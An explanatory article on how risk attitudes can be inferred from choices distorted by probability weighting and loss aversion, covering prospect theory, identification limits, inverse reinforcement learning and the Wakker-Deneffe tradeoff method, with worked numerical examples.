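# Learning human attitudes to risk from choices distorted by probability weighting and loss aversion

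## What a risk attitude is and how distorted probabilities hide it

A risk attitude is a person's disposition to accept or avoid uncertainty about the outcome of a choice. Someone who takes $40 over a coin toss for $100 gives up $10 on average for certainty, and economists call that person risk-averse. Someone who pays $2 for a ticket that returns $1 on average is, at least at that moment, risk-seeking. Economists and psychologists have long measured risk attitudes by offering people choices and inferring the attitudes from what they pick. Designers of AI systems now need to measure them too, because a system that selects investments or medical treatments for a person must account for how much risk that person wants to take.

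A person's attitude to risk is hard to infer from their choices because each choice depends on how much they value the outcomes, how much weight they give to the probabilities, and how strongly they react to losses. Quite different combinations of these can produce the same choice, so an observer who assumes the wrong combination will confuse distorted probabilities with a taste for risk.

### Expected utility

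In the technical sense a lottery is any option that gives listed outcomes with listed probabilities, for example a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is the average payout, here $10. Expected utility theory replaces the dollars with utilities, which measure what the outcomes are worth to the person, and adds up each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

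A common choice for u is a power function, u(x) = x^r. When r is below 1, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. This decline is called utility curvature, and under expected utility it is the only possible source of risk aversion. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit the expected utility formula exactly when they obey a short list of axioms. The most disputed axiom, independence, requires that any part two lotteries share not affect the choice between them.

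Researchers usually summarise a person's view of a lottery by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good. For a chance p of winning x, expected utility with a power function of exponent r gives a certainty equivalent of x·p^(1/r). With r = 0.88, a 10% chance of $100 is worth about $7.30, which is less than its average payout of $10. The probability equivalent of a sure outcome is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that would make a gamble equally good.

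People often violate the independence axiom, and they tend to do so in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two problems with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first, the managers chose between a certain $25,000 and an option that paid $25,000 if the change fell below a narrow band, nothing if it fell within the band, and $75,000 if it fell above. 68% chose the certain $25,000. The second problem was identical except that both options paid nothing if the change fell below the band, and 77% chose the option with the $75,000 payoff. Because the two problems differ only in a payoff that both options share, expected utility theory predicts the same choice in each, yet 53% of the managers switched from the first option to the second. Removing a small risk of getting nothing seems to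 matter far more when it makes the payoff certain than when some risk remains.

### Weighted probabilities and losses

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, accommodates this by adding a probability weighting function, w(p), which turns a probability into the weight it gets in a choice, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. One first ranks the outcomes from best to worst. The best outcome gets the weight w of its own probability. Each later outcome gets w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better. For example, a lottery might offer a 10% chance of $100, a 40% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of nothing. Under the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, the three weights are about 0.19, 0.23 and 0.58, so the best and worst outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and the middle outcome gets less.

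The ranking step keeps the model from predicting that people will choose a clearly worse lottery. Suppose a model weighted every probability separately instead. On the same curve, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186 and a 5% chance gets 0.132, so two 5% chances together get 0.263. A person following that model would prefer a 5% chance of $100 plus a 5% chance of $99 to a 10% chance of $100, even though the first lottery has the same total chance of winning and sometimes pays less. The original 1979 version of prospect theory had this defect and dealt with it by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before they evaluate the rest.

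Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, keeps the ranking and adds a reference point, the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. Usually this is the status quo. Their value function has two branches:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^β for losses

The multiplier λ is loss aversion: how many times more a loss counts than a gain of equal size. The theory also allows a separate weighting function for each side, and for losses the ranking starts from the worst outcome. An option that wins x with probability p and otherwise loses y is therefore worth w⁺(p)·v(x) + w⁻(1 − p)·v(−y). For the weighting function Tversky and Kahneman chose a formula with one parameter:

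w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. Below 1 the curve takes the shape of an inverted S, steep near impossibility and certainty and flat between, so that people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a rival from axioms:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

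(This α is unrelated to the power in the value function.) Prelec's curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 0.37, whatever α is. The choice of formula matters more at some probabilities than at others. With α at 0.65, Prelec's formula gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.18, close to the Tversky-Kahneman figure, but it gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.79, compared with 0.71 under the Tversky-Kahneman formula. Both formulas are still widely used. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, gathered 812 estimates from 166 papers. About a third used the Tversky-Kahneman formula, and two fifths used Prelec's or a version of it with a second parameter that raises or lowers the whole curve.

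Most later work borrows Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates: a power of 0.88 for both gains and losses, γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and λ of 2.25. The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each paid a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. The students compared each lottery with seven sure amounts shown on a computer, then with seven more closely spaced amounts to narrow the range. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused.

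Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full fourfold pattern. They were risk-seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk-averse for likely gains and unlikely losses, so a single label such as "cautious" would have fitted almost none of them. How a student treated likely gains hardly predicted how they treated unlikely losses, with an average correlation of 0.05. The answers were also noisy. When students saw the same lotteries again in another session, their two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55 on average.

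Loss aversion showed up in lotteries that mixed gains with losses. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. The ratio of these amounts is not λ itself, because it also depends on the probability weights for an even chance of a gain and of a loss. Another pair of problems isolated the effect of the reference point. Students named the gain that would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning that gain as good as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The median was $112, so they wanted $62 more in gain to make up for $30 more in loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to all the fixed amounts, which turned every loss into a gain, and the extra gain needed to make up for the same $30 difference fell to $29. Rank-dependent utility has no reference point and cannot explain so large a change from so small a shift.

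### Misjudging a probability and misweighting it

The weighting function applies to probabilities that the person knows because the experimenter has shown them on the screen. Outside the laboratory, people must first judge how likely something is, and this probability judgment can be wrong independently of any distortion from weighting.

Consider two homeowners who face a 1% yearly chance of a flood. One believes the chance is 4% and weights it proportionally. The other knows it is 1% but weights losses as the median student in the 1992 study did, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.04. Both will pay the same for insurance, so nobody could tell from their policies which homeowner has which distortion. A flood map showing the true chance would change only the first homeowner's mind. The two distortions can also combine. A homeowner who believed the chance was 4% and then applied the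 1992 curve to it would act on a weight of nearly 0.10.

Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, built this separation into a two-stage model, in which people first judge how probable an event is and then choose as prospect theory describes, treating their judgment as a given probability. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* uses the same two stages and attributes the non-proportional weights in people's choices to both. In their experiments, Fox and Tversky could separate the stages because they asked people for probabilities as well as valuations, whereas choices alone would show only the combined effect of the two stages.

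The two distortions also do not always bias choices in the same direction. *The Coexistence of Overestimation and Underweighting of Rare Events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) examined choices in which people learn the odds from repeated experience rather than from a description. In such choices, people can overestimate how often a rare event happens and still give it too little weight when they choose. Most of the choices an AI system observes in someone's daily behaviour are of this kind, whereas the 1992 parameters describe choices between options with stated odds.

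### How a machine learns from choices

Preference learning is the fitting of a reward or utility function to people's comparisons between options. Much of the training of language models relies on it. As *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard approach, developers learn a reward model from pairwise comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to align the language model with that reward. The link between values and choices is nearly always the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley-Terry model:

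P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·[V(A) − V(B)]))

V is the value of an option, and β, which is unrelated to the exponent for losses, sets how noisy the choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, they pick the better option almost every time. The learner, which is the program that fits the model, searches for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when the data come from many people, the resulting single score is an aggregate that depends on who was sampled and how the fitting was done, and need not match the attitude of anyone in the sample.

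Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains a sequence of observed actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a large application in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips. Here the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/σ), where Q is the reward the person can expect from that action onwards and σ is the noise. With only two actions, this reduces to the logistic rule above. Rawat and Rust stress that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. This is a problem of identification, the question of whether a kind of data, even in unlimited quantity, could settle the value of a parameter.

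Risk enters through V, the value a learner assigns to an option. Most learners set the value of an uncertain option to its average reward, which assumes expected utility. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), a paper on robots, argues that this can conflate what people value with how they weight uncertainty, and replaces the average with cumulative prospect theory. The general problem is called misspecification, which means that a learner assumes a wrong model of how people choose.

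For example, a person with the 1992 parameters and a β of 1 might choose between $12 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. The person values the cash at about 8.9 and the lottery at about 10.7, so they take the lottery roughly 86% of the time. A learner with the right power, 0.88, but no weighting function values the lottery at 5.8 and predicts that choice only 4% of the time. The fitting procedure can reduce this mismatch by raising the power, which wrongly makes the person look fond of risk, or by lowering β, which wrongly makes them look erratic.

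### One person, two answers

The size of the error is easy to see in certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a person finds as good as a gamble. For the same person, with a power of 0.88 and γ of 0.61, we can calculate the certainty equivalents of a 10% chance and a 90% chance of $100.

The weighting formula turns 10% into 0.186 and 90% into 0.712. The certainty equivalent is $100·w(p)^(1/0.88), which gives about $14.80 and $67.90. Curvature has a small effect on both. Alone, it would lower the values from $10 to $7.30 and from $90 to $88.70. Weighting accounts for the rest of the change, doubling the value of the 10% chance and taking about $20 off the value of the 90% chance.

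A learner that assumes expected utility can fit each answer only by adjusting the curvature of the utility function. It solves p·100^r = c^r, which gives r = ln p / ln(c/100). The first answer gives an r of about 1.21, which indicates risk seeking, and the second gives about 0.27, which indicates extreme risk aversion. The true power is 0.88 in both cases.

Errors of this size carry over into advice. Suppose the learner must now set this person's selling price for an even chance of $100. A power of 1.21 gives about $56 and a power of 0.27 gives about $8, while the person's own figure is $37. Pooling the two answers does not fix the estimate, because no single power reproduces both, and the compromise depends on how many long shots and near-certainties happened to be in the data.

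The medians that Tversky and Kahneman recorded behave in the same way. For lotteries that paid $100 or nothing, the power that expected utility would need falls steadily as the chance of winning rises:

| Chance of $100 | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Power inferred under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | 1.52 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | 1.00 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | 0.68 |
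| 75% | $75 | $52 | 0.44 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | 0.21 |

A learner that happened to ask only about 25% chances would report a person with no risk aversion at all.

### What "true risk attitude" could mean

A learner with a corrected model could recover both parameters perfectly, 0.88 and 0.61. Its designers would still have to decide which of them belongs to the person's true attitude to risk and which is a distortion that a helpful system should remove before acting.

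On the narrowest reading, a person's true risk attitude is the curvature of their utility function alone. An adviser estimates the full prospect-theory model, discards the probability weighting and loss aversion, and uses the remaining utility function to maximise the client's expected utility. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed this in 2001 as a way of serving a client's real values. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, calls the procedure "CPT debiasing" and disputes that the utility function isolates what a person values. For the person in the example, the procedure values the even chance of $100 at about $45.

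A wider reading counts probability weighting as part of the risk attitude. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of rank-dependent utility as a theory of rational choice, on which someone may reasonably care more about how badly things could turn out than the probabilities alone would warrant. On this reading, the even chance is worth the $37 that the person says it is. It is less clear whether loss aversion also belongs in the attitude. Buchak's theory leaves it out, while other writers hold that neither weighting nor loss aversion justifies overriding anyone's choice. Thoma points out that choices alone may not reveal whether a person really cares more about losses or merely reacts to how the options are described.

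The remaining possibility is that the true attitude is whatever the person would endorse on reflection. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) take this view in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They showed 596 Cornell University students where their choices about retirement investments conflicted, and let them revise those choices. They assume the revised choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without error. On this view, nobody can compute the price of the even chance from the two parameters. The system would have to ask the person in the example, who might settle on $45, stay at $37 or name some other figure.

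## What choices can reveal in principle

The worked example above assumed that the person has a power of 0.88 and a γ of 0.61. Even if this person answered any number of questions about lotteries without error, a learner might still be unable to work out the two numbers, because very different people give identical answers to some kinds of question.

### Lotteries with one prize

Many risk questions offer a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing. With u(0) set to 0, such a lottery is worth w(p)·u(x). Now raise both functions to the same positive power k:

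w(p)^k · u(x)^k = (w(p)·u(x))^k

Raising positive numbers to a positive power does not change their order, so a person with the new functions makes exactly the same choices as a person with the old ones, and no number of such choices can determine k. This includes choices between a lottery and a sure amount, since a sure amount is a lottery with p = 1 and w(1)^k is still 1.

Setting k = 2 gives the person in the example a power of 1.76 and weights of w(p)². Utility changes from slightly concave, where each further dollar adds a little less than the last, to convex, where each adds more. The weight on a 10% chance falls from 0.186 to 0.035, and the person goes from overweighting long shots to underweighting every probability between 0 and 1, because w(p)² is below p throughout that range. Under both descriptions the person values a 10% chance of $100 at $14.80, so lotteries of this kind cannot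 even establish whether someone overweights small probabilities.

This problem has affected published estimates. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, reported a best-fitting power of 0.941 and a γ of 0.715 from lotteries with one non-zero prize. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, correctly replied that a power of exactly 1 fits the same data equally well once the weighting function is raised to the power 1/0.941. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, Wakker (2024) conceded that Bernheim and Sprenger's main tests did not rely on the disputed estimates.

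Software will often return a single answer anyway, because the researcher has chosen the formula. Squaring the Tversky-Kahneman function produces a curve outside the Tversky-Kahneman family, so a program restricted to that family cannot fit it. Prelec's two-parameter formula, exp(−b·(−ln p)^α), makes the ambiguity visible, because raising it to the power k multiplies b by k and so gives a whole line of equally good fits. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) warn that with one-prize lotteries the functional form alone determines the estimates, and advise researchers to use lotteries with several non-zero prizes.

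Noisy answers can also seem to break the tie. Under the logistic rule, the chance of a mistake depends on the difference between two values, and squaring the values changes that difference. The learner would then be estimating k entirely from the pattern of mistakes. If that chance depended on the ratio of the values instead, the learner could offset any change in k by changing the noise parameter, and the tie would return.

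### Adding a second prize

An even chance of $100 or $50 is worth w(0.5)·u(100) + (1 − w(0.5))·u(50) under rank-dependent utility. Raising w and u to a power no longer raises the whole expression to that power, because it is now a sum. The two descriptions therefore give different prices:

| Lottery | Power 0.88, weights w(p) | Power 1.76, weights w(p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $14.80 | $14.80 |
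| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $37.40 | $37.40 |
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $67.90 | $67.90 |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | $59.00 | $52.30 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | $70.50 | $61.10 |

Tversky and Kahneman asked their students about the last two lotteries in 1992, and the median answers were $59 and $71. Those answers favour the concave description, which the single-prize answers alone could not have done.

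The one-prize data leave the price of the last lottery even less certain than the gap between $70.50 and $61.10 suggests, because k can take any positive value. The price is about $94.60 at k = 0.1 and about $52.70 at k = 5. As k increases from zero to infinity, the price takes every value between $100 and $50. A learner could predict every one-prize choice perfectly and still know only that this price lies between the two prizes.

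### When both functions are unique

*A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem* (Abdellaoui, 2002) shows that if a person's preferences fit rank-dependent utility, those preferences determine the weighting function completely and the utility function up to its zero point and unit. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. The curvature of the utility function does not depend on either, so the preferences determine it too.

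The method behind the result compares changes in probability while making utility cancel out. Abdellaoui illustrates it with a famous pair of problems from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Write A for the utility gained in going from nothing to $1 million, and B for the utility gained in going from $1 million to $5 million. In rank-dependent utility, each of these steps gets w of the chance of reaching at least that far, so the two preferences mean:

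A > A·w(0.99) + B·w(0.10), and hence A·[1 − w(0.99)] > B·w(0.10)

A·w(0.10) + B·w(0.10) > A·w(0.11), and hence B·w(0.10) > A·[w(0.11) − w(0.10)]

Since B·w(0.10) lies between the other two quantities, A·[1 − w(0.99)] must exceed A·[w(0.11) − w(0.10)], and A cancels. The last percentage point before certainty therefore carries more weight than the step from 10% to 11%, regardless of how much the person values the money. Exact indifferences give the learner equations instead of inequalities, so it can divide the range from 0 to 1 into steps of equal weight, as small as needed. It can then use the weights to find utilities. If the person is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a chance p of $5 million and otherwise nothing, the utility of $1 million lies a fraction w(p) of the way from the utility of nothing to that of $5 million.

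Three outcomes are enough, provided that the person strictly ranks them and compares lotteries over them at every probability. Earlier proofs needed a continuous range of outcomes, such as money. Abdellaoui's proof also covers outcomes without such a range, such as health states or houses. Its requirements are still strong. The person must rank every pair of lotteries without cycles, respect dominance, have preferences that vary continuously, and judge consistently which step in probability matters more. Abdellaoui and Bertrand Munier tested the last requirement on 36 people and found no significant inconsistency on average, but they clearly rejected expected utility's requirement that equal steps in probability have equal weight.

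The theorem guarantees nothing if rank-dependent utility is the wrong model. Suppose the person tells the learner that the even chance of $100 or $50 is worth $61 to them. Under rank-dependent utility, the learner would infer the convex description in the table. But a model that weights each probability separately, ignoring ranks, gives $61.20 with the original power of 0.88 and the original w. A third lottery would distinguish the two models, since the rank-free model values an even chance of $100 or $99 at about $82, which is less than the $99 prize. But the learner has to consider both models and think to ask about such a lottery.

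Experimenters disagree about whether ranks matter as the theory requires. Bernheim and Sprenger varied the size of one payoff so that its rank changed, and found no evidence that the relative weights changed with its rank. Wakker attributes this to small differences between the payoffs and to a format that encouraged shortcuts. He also gives an extreme example of the problem that ranking fixes, in which applying the 1992 parameters to each prize separately gives a certainty equivalent of 6.9 for a lottery over 99 slightly different prizes, all just above 1. He cites other experiments that did find rank dependence, though some of them also found violations of it. The theorem is therefore best taken as a guarantee about an idealised person, and experimenters have not settled how closely real people resemble that person.

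Learning attitudes to losses requires further data. In *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, Chateauneuf and Wakker (1999) prove that in the full theory, preferences also determine both weighting functions, and determine the value function up to a positive multiple. Their proof takes the reference point as given and assumes a continuous range of outcomes. An observer of everyday choices may not know whether someone who expected a $50 refund sees $20 as a gain or a loss, and would have to learn that too.

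Choices don't reveal loss aversion when the lotteries being compared contain only gains or only losses, because λ then multiplies either all the values or none of them and doesn't affect the choice. Choices between lotteries that mix gains and losses do depend on λ, but Fehr-Duda and Epper point out that these alone are not enough to identify it unless the researcher restricts the other parameters. For example, the median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to offset an even chance of losing $100. This implies a λ of 1.72 with a power of 0.88 and the 1992 weights, 1.86 if the learner instead assumes equal weights for gains and losses, and 2.02 if it also assumes linear value.

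### When nobody states the odds

All the results so far concern lotteries with stated probabilities. When probabilities aren't stated, choices reveal only a combined weight. In Fox and Tversky's two-stage model, this weight is w(P(E)), where P(E) is the person's judgment of how probable event E is. If the learner applies an increasing transformation to every judgment and undoes it inside w, the model predicts the same choices.

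More varied prizes helped to separate w from utility, but they cannot separate a person's judgment of an event's probability from the weight given to that judgment, because the two always enter the value of an option together. *Derivation of a cardinal utility through a weak trade-off consistency requirement* obtains a utility function unique up to zero point and unit without assuming any given probabilities. In principle, a learner could therefore recover the curvature of someone's utility from bets on unknown events without knowing whether the person misjudges the odds or misweights them.

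A learner could avoid this problem by assuming that people's judgments obey the laws of probability and that w is the same for every event. Someone equally happy to bet on rain or on no rain must then think each has a 50% chance, whatever the shape of w. But people's probability judgments for separate possibilities often add up to more than their judgment for the whole, so the assumption would introduce a different error into the estimate.

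Asking people for their judgments, as Fox and Tversky did, reveals the probabilities behind their choices only if the numbers they give are the ones that guide those choices. Matching the event to a stated chance avoids this problem. The learner looks for the probability p at which the risk of losing a given sum on the spin of a wheel seems exactly as bad to the person as the risk of losing it in a flood. If the person treats judged and stated probabilities alike, w(P(E)) equals w(p), so p equals P(E), whatever the weighting function or the value of the money. In the earlier example, the homeowner who misjudged the risk would match the flood to 4%, and the other would match it to 1%. However, people often prefer stated odds to vague ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. For someone with this preference, the matched chance reflects both their judgment of the risk and their dislike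 of not knowing the odds.

The distinction between misestimating a probability and misweighting it matters even when a person's behaviour looks faultless. Barron and Yechiam found that people can overestimate the probability of a rare event and still underweight it, so the two errors may cancel. Someone who believes a 10% risk is 15%, and gives 15% a weight of 0.10, will make the choices that maximise expected utility. An adviser who corrected only the estimate would make this person's choices worse by that standard.

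### Goals and biases

Rank-dependent utility already assumes a great deal about how a person's mind turns values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer about a person's preferences without such assumptions. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's competence and biases. They assume the learner knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help it.

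Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof pairs the chosen reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what reward it receives. The practical consequences could be serious. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable reward, and whatever policy the learner adopts, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half of the maximum possible.

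Results of this generality usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations, and the more surprising part of the paper is an argument that this does not happen here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so the behaviour's own length is close to a minimum. They then construct three explanations that add almost nothing to it:

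- The person wants nothing at all and acts by a fixed rule.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to perform each action that they in fact perform.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, hates each of those actions, and always does what they hate most.

A sensible account of the person, with recognisable goals and specific biases, would probably need a longer program than any of these. Reversing every goal and the planner's response to it would give another account of about the same length. Simplicity would therefore give the learner no reason to prefer an account in which the person wants to be healthy over one in which they want to be ill but choose badly.

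This second step is less secure than the first. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem, and call the results semi-formal. But anyone who objects on these grounds would have to explain why one language is the right one for describing people, and that would itself be an assumption about people.

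In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prizes and states the probabilities, which removes some of this ambiguity. A long-standing problem in inverse reinforcement learning is that behavior in one task may fit several goals, and observing a rational person in enough different tasks can solve it. But more tasks do not rule out the three strange explanations, because each can reproduce a person's answers to any list of lotteries. The form of rank-dependent utility does rule them out. The model requires people to prefer better lotteries to worse ones, which excludes the person who wants nothing and the person who pursues what they hate. It also attaches utility to outcomes and gives $50 the same utility in every question, which excludes the person who values the act of choosing.

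For small sums of money, few people would dispute these assumptions. They are more doubtful when a person cares how an outcome comes about. A patient who refuses a risky operation may care about the regret of having chosen it, so "death after surgery I agreed to" may be a different outcome from "death from the disease". If outcomes are described this finely, the learner could explain almost any apparent probability weighting as ordinary expected utility.

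Even with small sums and perfect data, choices cannot reveal whether the weighting function w belongs in the planner, as a bias, or among the person's goals, because both versions predict the same choices in every lottery. Abdellaoui's theorem establishes only what w is, so it cannot settle the disagreement between the narrow and wide readings of a true risk attitude.

Inferring a person's reward from their choices requires assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge one another to be irrational, and often agree about it, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions. Asking the person whether a choice was a mistake also relies on them, because the answer is itself behaviour that the learner must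 decide to trust.

### Learning a range instead of a single answer

Sequences of actions raise the same difficulties with more unknowns. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, an older method in econometrics. The econometric method tries to infer from people's actions what rewards they seek, how much they discount the future and where they believe each action leads. A common shortcut is to assume that these beliefs are correct, but any error in them must then show up elsewhere in the model. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

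For example, a driver might accept up to 5.1 extra minutes on the road to avoid a 10% chance of a 30-minute delay. If the learner assumes that she knows the odds and weights them proportionally, it will infer that a minute of delay is 1.7 times as bad for her as a minute of driving. But she may dislike both equally and either believe the chance is 17%, or know it is 10% and give it a weight of 0.17, as the median student in the 1992 study did for losses. In either case, a navigation system that used the inferred reward would mislead her on a route where the delay is certain, because neither distortion affects certain outcomes.

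The treatment of noise also involves a hidden judgment about whether people make mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that in the econometric method a person always picks the best option and looks erratic only because the observer cannot see everything that affects the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same logistic rule as a slightly faulty planner. In an earlier example, someone offered $12 or a 10% chance of $100 took the cash about 14% of the time. Cash may have been the better option for them on those occasions, as the econometric method assumes, or they may have made a mistake, but the choice frequencies are the same either way.

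If the data cannot single out one explanation, a learner can keep all those that fit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this idea to an agent's model of the world, and derives bounds on what the agent might do in new conditions, covering every possibility consistent with its past behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply it to rewards. Most current methods, they observe, pick an arbitrary reward from the set of candidates and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action whose worst error, across the whole set, is smallest:

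chosen action = the x that minimises the largest loss L(r, x) over all rewards r that fit the data

When the learner that has seen only one-prize lotteries must price an even chance of $100 or $50, any price between the two amounts fits its data. The rule therefore selects $75, which could be off by up to $25. If the designers assume that the power lies between 0.5 and 1, the range narrows to between $68.70 and $78.50. The rule then selects about $73.60, and the error cannot exceed $4.90. The same data would let the learner price another one-prize lottery without error. Lazzati and Metelli accordingly measure how uninformative a dataset is for a particular task. This suits risk attitudes well, because a system can find out before acting whether its ignorance of the person affects the decision it faces.

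The range of possible rewards can also shrink as more people contribute data, even if all of them make mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each person's behaviour can fall short of the best possible, and keep only the rewards that respect every limit. They prove that this set never grows as people join, and that with sufficiently varied behaviour it can come close to the set an ideal demonstrator would have revealed, even though no such demonstrator exists. However, someone has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Some useless candidates also remain, such as a reward that is the same for every action, so Kim and colleagues add further conditions to remove them.

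The method also assumes that everyone is pursuing the same reward with varying success. This is reasonable when several operators are teaching a robot one task, but two investors who hold different amounts of shares may want different amounts of risk. Treating that difference as error would assign both investors an attitude to risk that neither has.

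## Laboratory methods that cancel probability weighting

Abdellaoui's theorem describes what a learner could infer from unlimited, error-free answers. An experimenter usually has about an hour with each participant, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a list of questions that became one of the most popular in economics, but the answers depend on both utility curvature and probability weighting and cannot separate the two.

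The list has ten rows. In every row, the participant chooses between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries have the same chance p of paying their higher prize, and this chance rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Most people begin with the safer lottery and switch further down. Under rank-dependent utility, they switch once p is large enough that

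w(p)·[u(3.85) − u(2.00)] > (1 − w(p))·[u(1.60) − u(0.10)]

Curvature changes the differences in brackets and weighting changes their multipliers, but the experimenter observes only the row where the person switches. The person in the earlier examples, with a power of 0.88 and a γ of 0.61, would choose the safer lottery in the first six rows. Without probability weighting, the same person would choose it in only the first four, as would someone who cared only about the average payout. An analyst who assumes expected utility would infer a power between about 0.32 and 0.59 from the six safe choices. A longer list with smaller steps in p would locate the switch more precisely, but the analyst would still have to estimate both the power and γ from one switching row.

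### The tradeoff method

Certainty equivalents and probability equivalents have the same weakness when the analyst assumes expected utility. In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed questions in which the weights cancel. The experimenter fixes a probability p, two reference amounts r and R, with R the larger, and a starting amount x₀ above both. The participant then names the amount x₁ that makes these two lotteries equally good:

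- x₁ with probability p, otherwise r
- x₀ with probability p, otherwise R

Someone who takes the first lottery gives up the difference between R and r in one event, and the increase from x₀ to x₁ in the other event has to make up for it. The next question keeps p, r and R, puts x₁ in the place of x₀, and asks for a new amount x₂. Writing w for the weight w(p), the two answers mean:

w·u(x₁) + (1 − w)·u(r) = w·u(x₀) + (1 − w)·u(R)

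w·u(x₂) + (1 − w)·u(r) = w·u(x₁) + (1 − w)·u(R)

Moving the terms with w to one side gives:

w·[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w)·[u(R) − u(r)]

w·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w)·[u(R) − u(r)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing both by w gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀). The step from x₀ to x₁ is therefore worth as much to the person as the step from x₁ to x₂, and the experimenter learns this without knowing w. Further questions extend the chain to x₃, x₄ and so on, with the same increase in utility at each step.

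Suppose that p is 50%, r is $10, R is $50 and x₀ is $100. Two people with the same power of 0.88 would give these answers:

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the 1992 weighting for gains | $100 | $167 | $237 | $309 | $384 |
| With no weighting | $100 | $148 | $198 | $249 | $302 |

The person who underweights an even chance needs larger amounts as compensation. But an analyst who fits a power function to either row recovers an exponent of 0.88, because the dollar steps in both rows widen at the rate that exponent implies. If utility were linear, the steps within each row would be equal.

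The method works for any w above zero, so nobody has to state the odds. Wakker and Deneffe note that the uncertain event could be an election result, or that the experimenter could simply say that a prize will "probably" come. A participant may misjudge the chance, misweight it or both, as long as they do so in the same way in every question. The amounts must also keep the same ranking, which is why x₀ starts above R, and in prospect theory they must all be gains or all be losses. Otherwise the weight on the same event could change between lotteries.

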